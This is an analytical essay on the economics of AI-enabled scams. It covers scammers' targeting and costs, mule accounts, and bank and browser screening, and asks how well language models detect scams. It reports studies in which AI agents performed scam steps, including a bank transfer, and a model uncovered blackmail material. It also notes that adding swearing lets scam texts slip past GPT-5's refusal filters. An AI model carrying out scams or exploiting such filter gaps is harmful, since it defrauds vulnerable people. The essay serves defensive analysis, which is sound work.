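Phone calls have been expensive for scammers because a caller can only speak to one person at a time. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested GPT-4o, a model that could listen and speak, on five scams, with five attempts at each. The model was given a web browser and succeeded in 9 of the 25 attempts (36%). The hardest scam required it to log into a real Bank of America account and transfer money out. One of the five attempts at this scam worked, and it took 26 browser actions and about three minutes.

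The reported cost of under 75 cents per success averages only the successful calls. If failed calls cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success is about $1.80 across the whole series and about $12.50 for the bank transfer alone. For many of the scams, most failures were transcription errors, such as a misheard password, which better speech recognition would reduce. More importantly, the researchers played the victim themselves and acted as if they believed the caller, so Fang and colleagues measured whether an agent could carry out the steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade anyone.

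### How many targets have to pay

The profit equation gives the share of conversations (q) that must end in payment for a scam to break even. If each payment is $35 and there are no other costs, a scammer who spends 1 cent per conversation breaks even when one in 3,500 ends in payment. At 50 cents per conversation, which buys about five and a half minutes of work at the Russian wage above, one in 70 must end in payment.

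Given these thresholds, an automated scam could make money even if people were much harder to fool than Squire's models. Her guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along. If real people paid a hundred times less often, about one conversation in 480 would succeed. At that rate, the human-run scam would lose money, but the automated one would still make some. Cheap conversations also let a scammer pursue people who would once have been a waste of time.

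But scammers have costs besides the model. Squire notes that a working scam also needs a real listing, an account that moderators don't delete, and a way to move the money. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds often pay $70 to $100 for the identity behind a social media or dating profile. Suppose a marketplace account also costs $70. If the platform closes it after 100 conversations, the account adds 70 cents to the cost of each conversation, far more than the model does.

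| Conversations before the account is closed | Successes needed, 1-cent conversation | Successes needed, 50-cent conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No account cost | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 70 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 438 | 1 in 61 |
| 100 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 29 |
| 10 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |

With free accounts, automation lets a scammer survive on a success rate 50 times lower. If an account lasts for 100 conversations, the advantage shrinks to less than a factor of two, and at 10 conversations it nearly disappears. A platform can therefore remove most of the benefit of cheap conversation by closing fraudulent accounts early and making new ones expensive, without detecting whether a machine wrote the messages. If scammers can open accounts for a few cents each, though, the first row of the table is closer to the truth.

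Closing accounts early depends on spotting them, which is difficult when the messages look harmless. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues and ran them through three widely available content filters, none of which correctly identified any of them. Meta's Llama Guard 3 could recognise some kinds of fraud, flagging 98% of simulated tax scams and 76% of simulated online shopping scams. But the early weeks of a romance scam contain mostly friendly conversation, and the filters' categories cover topics such as crime, privacy and abuse. The experiment didn't test systems that use other evidence available to platforms, such as how many strangers an account contacts in a day.

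Delivery also costs money. The phishing study's figure of 1 cent per email is the cost of replacing the sending domain (the part of the address after the @), since spam filters start blocking a domain that sends too much. The figure assumes that a $1 domain lasts for about 100 emails. One cent is at least ten times what DeepSeek cost for both sides of a whole marketplace conversation. As models get cheaper, b, the cost of reaching a target, makes up more of the total.

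### Getting the money out

Stealing a bank password doesn't by itself give a thief any money. The thief can order a transfer from the victim's account, but the bank can trace and reverse it when the customer complains. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, explain that thieves get around this by sending the money to a mule, often someone who doesn't know they are taking part in a crime. The mule then passes it on by a method that nobody can reverse. When the bank takes back the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. Their later paper, *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011), links this to the American rule that banks must reimburse customers after a password theft.

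Florêncio and Herley argued that the bottleneck in online fraud was recruiting mules. Criminals had stolen millions of passwords, and these sold very cheaply, which makes sense if there weren't enough mules to empty the accounts. In that case, stealing more passwords would have lowered their price without much increasing the amount of money stolen.

In authorised payment fraud, victims make the transfer themselves, which makes it harder for them to get it reversed, but the scammer still needs an account to receive it. OHCHR describes the usual route as mule bank accounts, then cryptocurrency wallets, then brokers who return the money to the banking system. An AI agent that can talk to many people at once doesn't supply the bank accounts needed to receive their payments.

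If mule accounts are scarce, the people who control them can take much of what automation saves. In the invented text-message scam at the start, cutting the cost of a conversation from $20 to $2 raised the profit from $7,000 to $25,000. Launderers could increase their cut from 30% to 75% of the takings before that profit fell back to $7,000. They probably couldn't charge that much, because they compete with one another and scammers paid in cryptocurrency may not need a mule's bank account. Scammers who already launder their own money would keep the savings.

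A shortage of mule accounts affects small scams most. Suppose a mule account costs $100 and receives 20 payments before the bank closes it. That adds $5 per payment, which is about 14% of a $35 delivery fee but 0.25% of a $2,000 investment. Small scams become worth running when conversation is cheap, but expensive mule accounts push scammers back towards large payments. Getting accounts closed sooner, for example by using AI agents that pose as victims to find out where the money goes, has the same effect.

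Laundering is one of the jobs that syndicates least want to automate, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that it was too critical to hand over to a machine. Prices on the online marketplaces that serve scammers could show whether cashing out has become the main constraint. If agents have made it easy to find victims who will pay, fees for laundering and mule accounts should rise while prices for scripts, personas and hired chat workers fall.

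## Whom scammers target when conversation is nearly free

Most people who answer a scammer will never pay, so the scammer has to decide which of them are worth a conversation. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats this as a sorting problem. The scammer can pursue someone who never pays (a false positive) and waste the cost of the conversation, or ignore someone who would have paid (a false negative) and lose the payment. AI agents make false positives much cheaper, so a scammer who uses them should be less choosy.

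### Herley's model

In a population of N people, a fraction d is viable. The scammer can't see who is viable but has clues, such as a person's job, where they live, or whether they have fallen for a scam before. The scammer uses these clues to rank everyone and pursues the people above some cut-off. Those people include a share t of the viable targets and a share f of everyone else. Each success brings in G, which is the payment minus the costs of the conversation and of cashing out. Each failed pursuit costs C. Then

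**Profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]**

The first term in the brackets is the gain from viable targets, and the second is the money wasted on the others.

Lowering the cut-off raises both t and f. The first people it adds are the most promising of those left, and each later batch contains a smaller proportion of viable targets. Suppose a slightly lower cut-off raises t by dt and f by df. The scammer gains N × d × dt × G from the extra successes and loses N × (1 − d) × df × C on the extra failures. It pays to keep lowering the cut-off until these two amounts are equal, which happens where

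**dt/df = ((1 − d)/d) × (C/G)**

The left side is how quickly the scammer picks up viable targets compared with non-viable ones. On the right side, (1 − d)/d is the number of non-viable people for each viable one, and C/G is the cost of a failure as a fraction of the gain from a success. If the right side is large, the scammer should pursue only the most promising people. Equivalently, the scammer should pursue anyone whose chance of paying is above C/(C + G).

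The result also depends on how well the scammer can rank people. In Herley's main example, a scammer who compares a random viable person with a random non-viable one ranks the viable one higher 90% of the time. Suppose 1% of 100,000 people are viable, a success brings in $180, and a failure costs $20. (The dollar amounts are invented, but the nine-to-one ratio is Herley's.) The right side of the equation is then 99 × 1/9, or 11, and the best cut-off selects 34% of the viable people and 1.3% of the others.

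The scammer pursues 340 people who pay and about 1,290 who don't. He makes $61,200 from the first group and loses $25,800 on the second, which leaves him $35,400. Pursuing all 100,000 people would lose $1.8 million. He skips the other 660 people who would pay because they look too much like people who wouldn't.

If 10% of the population were viable instead of 1%, the scammer would pursue 82% of the viable targets. So when viable targets become ten times rarer, the number of victims falls by a factor of about 24.

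### Why the emails looked like scams

In the classic Nigerian email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Naming Nigeria seems like a bad choice, since by 2011 Google suggested "Nigerian Scam" to people who typed the country's name. The scammers were inventive about everything else and could easily have claimed to be from Switzerland.

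Herley argues that the email's implausible story filtered out people who wouldn't pay. Sending the email cost almost nothing, but dealing with each person who replied took effort. People who found the story ridiculous, searched for it online or asked a relative about it never wrote back, so the scammer wasted no effort on them. A more believable email would have drawn replies from more people who would pay, but from far more who wouldn't.

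The example above shows how much this matters. The table compares three opening messages that attract different mixtures of people, and it assumes the scammer pursues everyone who replies. The second and third mixtures come from lowering the cut-off on the same curve.

| Opening message | Viable people who reply | Others who reply | Profit at $20 per failure | Profit at $2 | Profit at 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
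| Crude | 340 | 1,290 | $35,000 | $59,000 | $61,000 |
| Plausible | 800 | 16,700 | −$190,000 | $111,000 | $141,000 |
| Very plausible | 980 | 61,600 | −$1,056,000 | $53,000 | $164,000 |

When each failure costs the scammer $20, only the crude message makes money. The plausible message is best at $2, and the very plausible one is best at 20 cents.

flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a critique of Herley's paper, objects that victims aren't simply gullible. It argues that the scam exploits a particular bias, and that victims are confident they can handle the situation even when friends and banks warn them. That may be true, but the model doesn't depend on why people pay. It only needs people who answer a crude message to pay more often than people who answer a plausible one. The bigger weakness is that Herley didn't measure this. He inferred it from the emails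 scammers chose to send, and they could have been copying each other.

### What changes when C falls

If C is zero, the scammer should pursue everyone, since a false positive costs nothing and any viable target adds to the profit. At 20 cents, the best cut-off in the example includes 98% of the viable targets and 62% of the others. Most of the new victims come from the first tenfold cut in cost, from $20 to $2. The second, to 20 cents, adds only 180 victims, but about 45,000 more people have a pointless conversation with a scammer.

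The share of conversations that end in payment (q in the profit equation) also falls, from 21% with the crude message to under 2% with the very plausible one. A scam can therefore become more profitable even as its conversion rate falls.

Smaller sums also become worth pursuing when conversation costs less. If each failed attempt costs a scammer $20, a target who would bring in $30 is worth pursuing only if they are at least 40% likely to pay, but if a failure costs 20 cents, a chance of less than 1% is enough.

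The effect is largest for scams that suit only a few people. Suppose the viable 1% consists of 20 equally large groups, and each group would fall for a different story. For a scammer with one story, only 0.05% of the population is viable. At $20 per failure, Herley calculates that the best strategy reaches 2% of the viable people, even if the scammer tries all 20 stories. If a failure costs 20 cents, the same curve gives about 68%. People whom scammers ignored because they needed an unusual story would lose most of that protection.

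Schneier and Raghavan (2023) made an early version of this prediction in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*. They argued that the labour of persuading people, not the number who replied, limited human-run scams, and that language models would remove this limit. They also expected models to catch people who would never believe the Nigerian story, because a model can be subtler and adapt to whatever the target says. In Herley's terms, d rises and C falls, and either change makes it worthwhile to pursue more people.

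*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about hacking. Attackers have had to choose between a generic attack on millions of people and a tailored attack on someone valuable. Ordinary people were safe from tailored attacks because they took too much work. To test whether language models change this, the researchers used half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. Searching all the emails for passwords, card numbers and similar data cost between $60 and $100, or less than 70 cents per employee. A model also found, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with a colleague, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

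Carlini and colleagues point out that attackers can tolerate mistakes. If a model is wrong about 10% of its targets, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. Tailored messages also cost little to write. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, generating an email based on someone's public social media posts cost between 0.2 and 0.4 cents. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) extends the argument to small companies, which no longer need to be individually valuable for an automated campaign to include them.

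### Are openings becoming more plausible?

Lu and Butler (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges from screenshots that people posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Posts about scams that try to get a reply, such as romance, fake job and "wrong number" scams, grew by about 100% a year, while posts about scams that try to get a click on a link grew by 57%. You'd expect this difference if conversation became cheaper.

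More than half of the exchanges date from 2025, and some of the growth surely comes from more people posting. That alone wouldn't explain why one kind grew faster, although people may be more likely to post a strange conversation than a fake delivery notice. The collection also leaves out scams that nobody recognised, which probably include the most convincing ones.

AI can't have started the change in openings, because "wrong number" scams were already the most common type in the collection in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Unlike the Nigerian email, a friendly text to the wrong person might get a reply from almost anyone. Scam compounds could use this opening because forced labour had already made conversation cheap, and they then sorted targets in the first few messages. The change therefore fits Herley's model quite well.

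Crude openings haven't disappeared. Lu and Butler found copies of a message that promises $50 million and fame to people who join the Illuminati and pay an advance fee. It is one of a set of heavily copied scripts that together make up less than 5% of the collection. Some scammers may still type every reply themselves, and for them a ridiculous opening remains the right choice.

There is also some evidence that scammers with AI use a wider range of stories. *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) includes OpenAI's description of a network from Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run several scams at once. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling sites offering bonuses, and police officers collecting fines. Someone who would ignore a romance scam might well pay a fake fine. The description doesn't include how many people paid, or show whether the network ran fewer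 kinds of scam before it used ChatGPT.

### Are scammers taking smaller sums from more people?

Total losses are almost useless for determining whom scammers target. Losses under $1,000 made up only about 1% of the dollar losses reported to the FTC in 2024, so doubling the number of these small thefts would barely have changed the total. Large losses also skew averages. According to Quartz (2026), Americans lost $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and about a fifth of the roughly one million people who reported one had lost money. The average loss was therefore about $17,500 per victim, but the median was $700.

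The number of people who pay is a more useful measure. The FTC received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%, and total losses rose by 25%. So about 40% more people reported a loss, and the average loss fell by around 11%, which fits the prediction. But the change is suspiciously large for a single year, and a different mix of sources in the FTC's database could explain part of it.

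Figures for young adults suggest the same. Young adults usually have less money to steal, so they should become more attractive targets as conversation gets cheaper. AARP, an American organisation for older people, uses FTC data to put the median loss for people in their twenties at about $417 in 2024. *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* puts it at $305 for 2025. But the total lost by Americans under 30 was only 20% higher than in 2021, so they account for little of the overall growth in losses.

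*Top Ten Scams of 2025* (2026), from the consumer website Fraud.org, analyses a smaller set of 1,376 complaints, with mixed results. People aged 26 to 35 rose from the fifth largest group of complainants to the second largest, according to Fraud.org's announcement, *New Report*. Yet the median loss to phishing and spoofing scams rose from $1,000 to $2,060. With so few complaints, either change could come from who happened to find the website.

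The surge in losses above $100,000 that the FTC found among older Americans doesn't contradict the prediction, because Herley's rule doesn't imply that scammers will give up on large payments. A target who might pay $100,000 was worth a lot of labour even when labour was expensive. When conversation is cheap, scammers run small scams as well as large ones, and the small ones add little to the totals.

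I'd want to see the number of victims at each size of loss, by type of scam, before concluding much from any of this.

### Costs that don't fall with the price of a model

Herley's C covers everything a scammer loses on a failed pursuit, and the fee for the AI model may be the smallest part. Replacing closed accounts could add 70 cents per conversation, as in the marketplace scam. That would raise C here from 20 to 90 cents and reduce the share of non-viable people worth pursuing from 62% to 30%.

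Exposure can cost more than that. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* notes that a scammer who pursues the wrong target may reveal a mule account, which defenders can then get closed. If this happens in one failed pursuit in 20 and a replacement account costs $100, C rises by $5 to $5.90. The scammer should then pursue only 6% of the non-viable people and 60% of the viable ones. Decoys that pose as victims make exposure more likely.

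The cost of a pursuit also varies by stage. An agent could chat with almost everyone for a few cents and still have to be strict about whom it passes to the senior specialists who, as Gressel and colleagues found, extract the money. By then it would at least have better information, which lets a scammer pursue more of the viable targets. For a scam that has to be very selective, with a right-hand side of 100, Herley shows that a scammer who ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time should pursue only 5% of the viable targets, while one who gets 99% right should pursue 59%.

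Scammers may also have little idea how many viable targets there are. Herley imagines one who overestimates the density of viable targets tenfold and the gain fivefold, and puts their own ranking ability at 99% when it is 90%. This scammer earns nearly 7,000 times less than expected. Even a scammer with the right figures can run out of money. If one pursuit in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, a $10,000 budget runs out before the first success about 60% of the time. At 20 cents per pursuit, the same budget pays for 50,000 attempts, which makes complete failure practically impossible and lets scammers learn by trial and error what they previously had to guess.

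The model also assumes that one scammer has the population to themselves and that d stays the same. If conversation is cheap for one scammer, it is cheap for all of them, and they will approach the same people. Some of those people will already have lost their savings, and others will have learned to distrust friendly strangers. If this reduced the viable share in the example from 1% to 0.1%, a scammer paying 20 cents per failure would again ignore about five in six of the people who would never pay.

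## What it costs to screen messages and payments

Banks and email providers have the scammer's sorting problem in reverse, since they look for a few frauds among many honest payments and messages. They can make a mistake by stopping an honest one (a false alarm) or by letting a fraud through. AI agents make close checks cheaper, but somebody still has to pay to check all the honest traffic.

### When to flag

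Suppose a payment has a probability p of being fraudulent. Letting a fraud through costs L, and a false alarm costs F. A bank that flags the payment expects to lose (1 − p) × F, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − p. A bank that lets it through expects to lose p × L. Flagging is cheaper when

**p > F/(F + L)**

This has the same form as Herley's rule for scammers, who should pursue anyone whose chance of paying is above C/(C + G).

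L depends on how far the scam has got. In the invented text-message scam at the start, 100,000 texts led to 1,000 conversations and 20 payments of $2,000. The expected loss is therefore 40 cents per text, $40 per conversation and $2,000 per payment. If a false alarm costs $1 at every stage, the thresholds are very different:

| Stage | Expected loss from a missed scam | Flag if the chance of fraud is above |
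| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening text | $0.40 | 71% |
| Conversation | $40 | 2.4% |
| Payment | $2,000 | 0.05% |

A phone should block a stranger's text only if it is probably a scam, while a bank should look into a payment on slight suspicion. In practice, F, the cost of a false alarm, is also higher for payments, since holding up a house purchase does more harm than hiding a text. If a false alarm costs $50, the bank's threshold rises to a 2.4% chance of fraud.

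The rule assumes that flagging a fraud always stops it. If flagging works only a share w of the time, w × L replaces L and the threshold rises.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector might catch 95% of frauds and wrongly flag 1% of honest payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, it would catch 95 of the 100 frauds in 100,000 payments. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest payments, or about ten false alarms for each fraud caught, so only 8.7% of its alarms would be correct.

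Fraud is usually rarer than that. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Union's banking regulator (EBA) and central bank (ECB), gives rates for Europe. UK Finance calculated an earlier British rate for Faster Payments, the system that carries instant bank transfers. The table shows how the same detector performs at each rate.

| Payments | Share that are fraudulent | False alarms per catch |
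| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | 1 in 1,000 | 10.5 |
| European cards, late 2024 | about 1 in 7,000 | 75 |
| British Faster Payments, 2021 (authorised fraud only) | 1 in 10,188 | 107 |
| European credit transfers, late 2024 | about 1 in 33,000 | 350 |

About ten false alarms per catch may be acceptable. Acting on such an alarm is worthwhile if the average fraud costs more than 10.5 times as much as a false alarm. At 350 false alarms per catch, the average fraud has to cost 350 times as much.

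Banks flag between 0.04% and 0.2% of payments, according to UK Finance. RPC's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the committee that checks the British government's cost estimates, gives a similar range, equal to 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments. The share of honest payments that banks flag therefore can't be much above 0.2%. It is harder to say how much fraud they miss as a result, because UK Finance didn't collect figures on the authorised frauds that banks prevented.

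Banks can also look for suspicious accounts instead of suspicious payments, which raises the base rate. BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment with the Bank of England, simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions. Criminals ran 1% of the accounts but made only 0.04% of the transactions. When the simulated banks flagged the riskiest 1% of their accounts, they found 44% of the criminal ones. More than half of the flagged accounts were therefore legitimate, or only about 1.3 false alarms for each criminal account found. The banks found 12% more when they also used warnings from the payment system, which has data on transfers between banks. The experiment modelled money laundering, not consumer scams, so its results are more relevant to finding mule accounts than to protecting someone about to pay.

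### What a false alarm costs a bank

Estimates of F vary widely. Moneyhub, a financial data company, estimates that an investigation costs about £7.20. BioCatch's *The value of precision in stopping scams* cites an estimate of more than $131 for each scam case that a bank handles. Feedzai (2026), which like BioCatch sells fraud detection, also counts lost sales and lost customers, and concludes that the hidden costs of false alarms can be nearly triple the fraud losses. All three companies stand to gain if false alarms look expensive.

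Even at the lowest estimate, £7.20 per false alarm, small scams are hard to police. A bank should investigate a £2,320 payment (the average authorised fraud in Britain) if the chance of fraud is above 0.3%, but for a £50 payment the chance has to be above 13%. Seven large payment firms told UK Finance that 45% of their authorised scams in 2021 were purchase scams under £300, which mostly look like normal spending. Such scams become more worthwhile when AI lowers the cost of talking to targets.

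False alarms also delay honest customers' payments. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have "reasonable grounds to suspect" fraud, according to the FCA, the financial regulator. The extra time helps with difficult cases. At one firm, 92% of confirmed scams took less than a day to resolve, but about 5% took longer than the next business day, the old limit. The RPC criticised the government for saying too little in its first draft about the honest payments that the new rule would slow down.

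Firms often can't tell whether an alarm was false. Another firm in the UK Finance paper cancelled any payment it hadn't cleared by the next business day, which happened in 38% of its alerts. Customers resubmitted the payment in 8% of all alerts, and the firm never found out what happened in the other 30%. Some of those customers had presumably recognized a scam, and others may have given up on a legitimate purchase or paid the scammer through another bank.

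Warnings are cheaper than delays, but customers can ignore them. In FICO's *Survey*, 14% of consumers had sent a payment after their bank warned them about a scam. If half the people who get a correct warning pay anyway, the bank raises twice as many false alarms for each fraud it stops.

Even after a bank refuses a payment, the customer may keep trying to send the money. UK Finance describes an 82-year-old woman who wanted to send £475,000 to a friend so he could buy a house. When her bank refused, she suggested a joint mortgage, then offered to buy the house herself, then asked to move the money back to an investment bank and send it from there. It took a police visit and her family to convince her that it was a romance scam. A 76-year-old customer of another bank kept going to her branch to have blocks removed, and lost £262,000 to a fake investment.

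### Blocklists and short-lived websites

Browsers screen websites mainly with blocklists. Chrome, Safari and Firefox use Google Safe Browsing, a list of dangerous addresses. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months, revisiting each every 30 minutes until it went offline. Safe Browsing flagged only 18.4% of them, and took 4.5 days on average to flag those.

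The average delay is misleading because a few very late detections pull it up. The median delay was 5.8 hours, but the median phishing site survived for only about 5.5 hours after entering the dataset. Safe Browsing flagged only about 3% of the sites while they were still up, and 84% of its detections came after the site had gone. Sites that imitated the US Postal Service had a median life of under two hours.

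Poor information sharing explains part of the gap. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry clearing house whose data Google couldn't access, so the 18.4% measures what Google found on its own. After *PhishLang* (2024) reported missed sites to Safe Browsing, detection of one type of site that uses code to hide from scanners rose from 35% to 73%.

Blocklist operators also have good reason to be cautious, since a false alarm can cut an honest business off from most of its customers. *CLASP* (2025) compared 17 commercial detection tools on 2,126 websites. When the tools flagged a site, they were right at least 98.9% of the time, but they caught only 7% to 44% of the phishing sites.

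CLASP's own detector, which uses language models, caught 85% of the phishing sites in the test. Of the sites it flagged, 81% were phishing, but so were nearly half of all the test sites. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 18% of the legitimate sites. At those rates, if one site in 1,000 were phishing, it would raise about 210 false alarms for each phishing site it caught.

### How well language models spot scams

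Lu and Butler gathered a large collection of real scam texts from Reddit and tested language models by asking whether each text looked like a scam.

| Model | Scams missed | Honest messages flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 18.8% | relatively few |
| Mistral Fraud | fewer on link scams, most on "wrong number" texts | 60.2% |

Mistral Fraud, which its developers had trained to detect fraud, was useless as a filter. Lu and Butler note that working spam filters usually keep both error rates below 1%, so none of the models was ready to replace one. The 0.5% error rate probably understates the real one, because the honest messages came from casual chats, and it's much easier to tell a scam from small talk than from a genuine message about a missed delivery.

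*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024. The models performed worst on "wrong number" texts, probably because the opening message may contain nothing fraudulent. Expert annotators couldn't classify 29% of the paper's 2,742 samples without further details, such as the sender's address, and the paper gives these cases a separate label. The models' scores are out of date, but better models would still need the missing details to classify such messages.

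Some models also refuse to process certain scams. GPT-5's filters rejected about 3.5% of the Reddit scam texts as inappropriate, often because of swearing, so a scammer could add swearing to avoid being classified. *Poster* (2026), a test on 100 Turkish phone calls, found the same problem with audio. Models classified transcripts almost perfectly but did worse on the recordings, mostly because their filters refused calls with swearing, threats or callers posing as police. A company that uses such a model has to decide how to handle the messages and calls it rejects.

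Reading a whole conversation helps a detector identify scams. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary and looks for signs such as a changing identity, requests for secrecy or a move to another app. It classified 97.8% of 278 test conversations correctly and raised false alarms on four of the 150 honest ones (2.7%). With so few false alarms, the true rate could easily be half or double that. At the measured rate, someone with 200 honest conversations a year would get about five false alarms.

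### What a user's agent changes

At $20 an hour, 30 seconds of a person's time spent on a message costs about 17 cents. CLASP ran all its checks on a website for less than half a cent, using models that are now old. A user's agent can therefore read everything as carefully as a suspicious person would, including messages the user would only have skimmed.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, rebuilt 363 scam websites and 53 honest ones to test six current models. When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents recognised 97% of the scams. False alarms ranged from none to 9%, depending on the model, and averaged about 4%. With one scam in 1,000 sites, that would still be about 40 false alarms per catch. (Agents do much worse when they are busy with a task and nobody has asked them to judge the site.)

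Telling an agent to be careful can also stop it from completing legitimate tasks. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams. Across three models, the warning lowered the deception rate (the share of runs on scam sites in which the agent took the harmful final step) by 24 percentage points. It also lowered the task completion rate on honest sites by 3 points. On average, the warning saves 0.24 × L on a scam site and costs 0.03 × F on an honest one, where F is now the cost of a failed errand. If a failed errand costs $10 and a scam costs $100, the warning saves more than it costs when more than about 1.2% of sites are scams.

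An agent can save money by examining only doubtful cases closely, but with ordinary traffic it needs a cheap filter that clears legitimate cases early. CLASP checks a site's address, then a screenshot, then the full code, and stops as soon as it finds signs of phishing. This lowered the cost from $4.75 to $3.18 per 1,000 sites, but only because many of the test sites were phishing. Legitimate sites go through every stage, so the saving would almost disappear with ordinary traffic. Adnan and colleagues' detector comes closer to filtering out legitimate cases early. It runs a light check on every message for links, phone numbers and email addresses, and verifies them only if it finds some. It reviews the conversation every five messages if nothing seems wrong, and every two if the threat is high.

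The agent can also look for evidence outside the message, which the undecided experts lacked. It can look up a company's real phone number, or ask the friend who supposedly needs money. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026), letting an older ChatGPT model consult a collection of confirmed scams cut false alarms from 17.2% to 3.5%, though the test used artificial scam messages. *PhishLumos* (2025) starts from one phishing address and traces the rest of the campaign, which it identified a median of eight days before a human analyst confirmed it. But agents don't necessarily make such checks on their own. Wu and colleagues told two models that they could consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs.

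### The cost per scam stopped

The defender pays to check every conversation, while the scammer pays only for the fraudulent ones. If s is the cost of checking a conversation, t the share of scams caught and f the share of honest conversations flagged, then

**Cost per scam stopped = [s + (1 − p) × f × F]/(p × t)**

Here p is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are scams. When scams become ten times rarer, stopping each one costs about ten times as much.

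The table compares three ways of screening conversations, using mostly invented numbers. A careful check costs half a cent, catches 95% of scams and flags 1% of honest conversations. Each false alarm costs the user $1. A simple filter costs the same as an address check in CLASP and passes on 98% of scams and 5% of honest conversations, including all those the careful check would wrongly flag. An outside check costs 5 cents per flagged conversation and clears 90% of false alarms and no scams.

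| Method | One scam in 1,000 | One scam in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful check on everything | $15.80 | $158 |
| Simple filter, then careful check | $11.00 | $110 |
| Simple filter, careful check, outside check | $2.00 | $19 |

In the example at the start of this section, stopping a scam conversation prevents an expected loss of $40. All three methods are worthwhile when one conversation in 1,000 is a scam, but only the method with the outside check is worthwhile when the rate is one in 10,000.

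The simple filter cuts the cost of checking by about 95%, but the total cost falls by only 30% because most of it comes from false alarms. Defenders will therefore benefit more from models that are more accurate, or that verify what they read, than from cheaper ones. The calculation also treats scammers' behaviour as fixed, although they rewrite messages that filters block.

Even $2 for screening is more than 100 times the cost of running a scam conversation, which averaged 1.5 cents for both sides in *I Do Intend to Deliver*. The defender can afford this as long as it prevents a larger loss, but the scammer can replace the lost conversation for almost nothing.

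### Privacy and lost contact

Screening also reduces privacy, and nearly all of that loss falls on people in honest conversations. If people would pay one cent per conversation to keep a machine from reading it, and the simple filter comes first, the lost privacy adds about $11 to the cost of each scam stopped at the higher base rate and $107 at the lower one. At the lower rate, even the best method in the table would then cost more than the $40 it saves.

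Adnan and colleagues note that these conversations can include family details, finances and emotional confessions, and that an AI company can later change its rules on keeping such data. They use models that people can run on their own machines, though their system still sends brand names and contact details to a search service. Sending a suspicious link to an outside service can also reveal who received it, because the address may contain a code unique to that person. Opening the link may show the scammer that somebody is reading. R Street's *Scams Were Already Awful. Then They Got AI* (2026) describes tools that analyse calls and texts on the phone, which avoids sending the conversation to a company but limits the size of the model.

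Wrongly discarded messages are harder to measure than wrongly blocked payments. A customer whose payment is blocked will usually notice and complain, but someone whose agent discards a recruiter's message or a text from an old friend with a new number may never know. The agent then gets no correction and can keep making the same mistake. It could instead put doubtful messages in a folder for the user to check, but checking them takes some of the time the agent saved, and the user could still fall for a scam in the folder.

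## What the spam-filter arms race showed

For more than twenty years, email providers have dealt with scammers who change their messages when filters block them. Each new filter made some part of spamming harder or more expensive, but spammers usually found a way round it. Some of the measures that hurt spammers most didn't depend on checking messages.

### Scoring words

The first filters blocked messages containing particular words, such as "Viagra", so spammers misspelled those words. In the early 2000s, filters began to use statistics instead. A naive Bayes filter, the standard type, counts how often each word appears in known spam and in legitimate mail. If "pills" is 16 times as common in spam, finding it in a message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by 16. The filter does this for every word, treating the words as independent (hence "naive"), and blocks the message if the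 final odds are high enough.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers responded to filters by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation and padding their messages with innocent ones. Padding takes the sender almost no effort, while the filter's operators have to collect new examples and rebuild the filter.

Around 2006, many spammers moved their text into pictures, which word filters couldn't read. Email providers tried software that recognises letters in images, so spammers added dots and wavy lines to make the letters harder to detect. When providers tried blocking copies of known pictures, spammers changed a few pixels in each copy. The switch to pictures mostly raised providers' costs, because a picture takes much more storage and processing than a few lines of text. Spammers paid little for the extra data because they sent it from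 other people's infected computers.

### A filter that expects padding

Dalvi and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter. Each change to a message has a cost for the spammer, who gains something if the message gets through. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the message past the filter, and makes them only if the gain is larger than the cost.

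Suppose a filter gives each word points, where each positive point doubles the odds that a message is spam and each negative point halves them. "Pills" gets 4 points, "cheap" gets 3, "linguistics" gets −3 and "syntax" gets −2. The filter blocks any message that scores above 3, which means odds of more than 8 to 1. "Cheap pills" scores 7. Adding "linguistics" lowers the score to 4, still too high, but adding "syntax" too lowers it to 2, and the message gets through. If each added word costs the spammer 1 and a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer gains 18.

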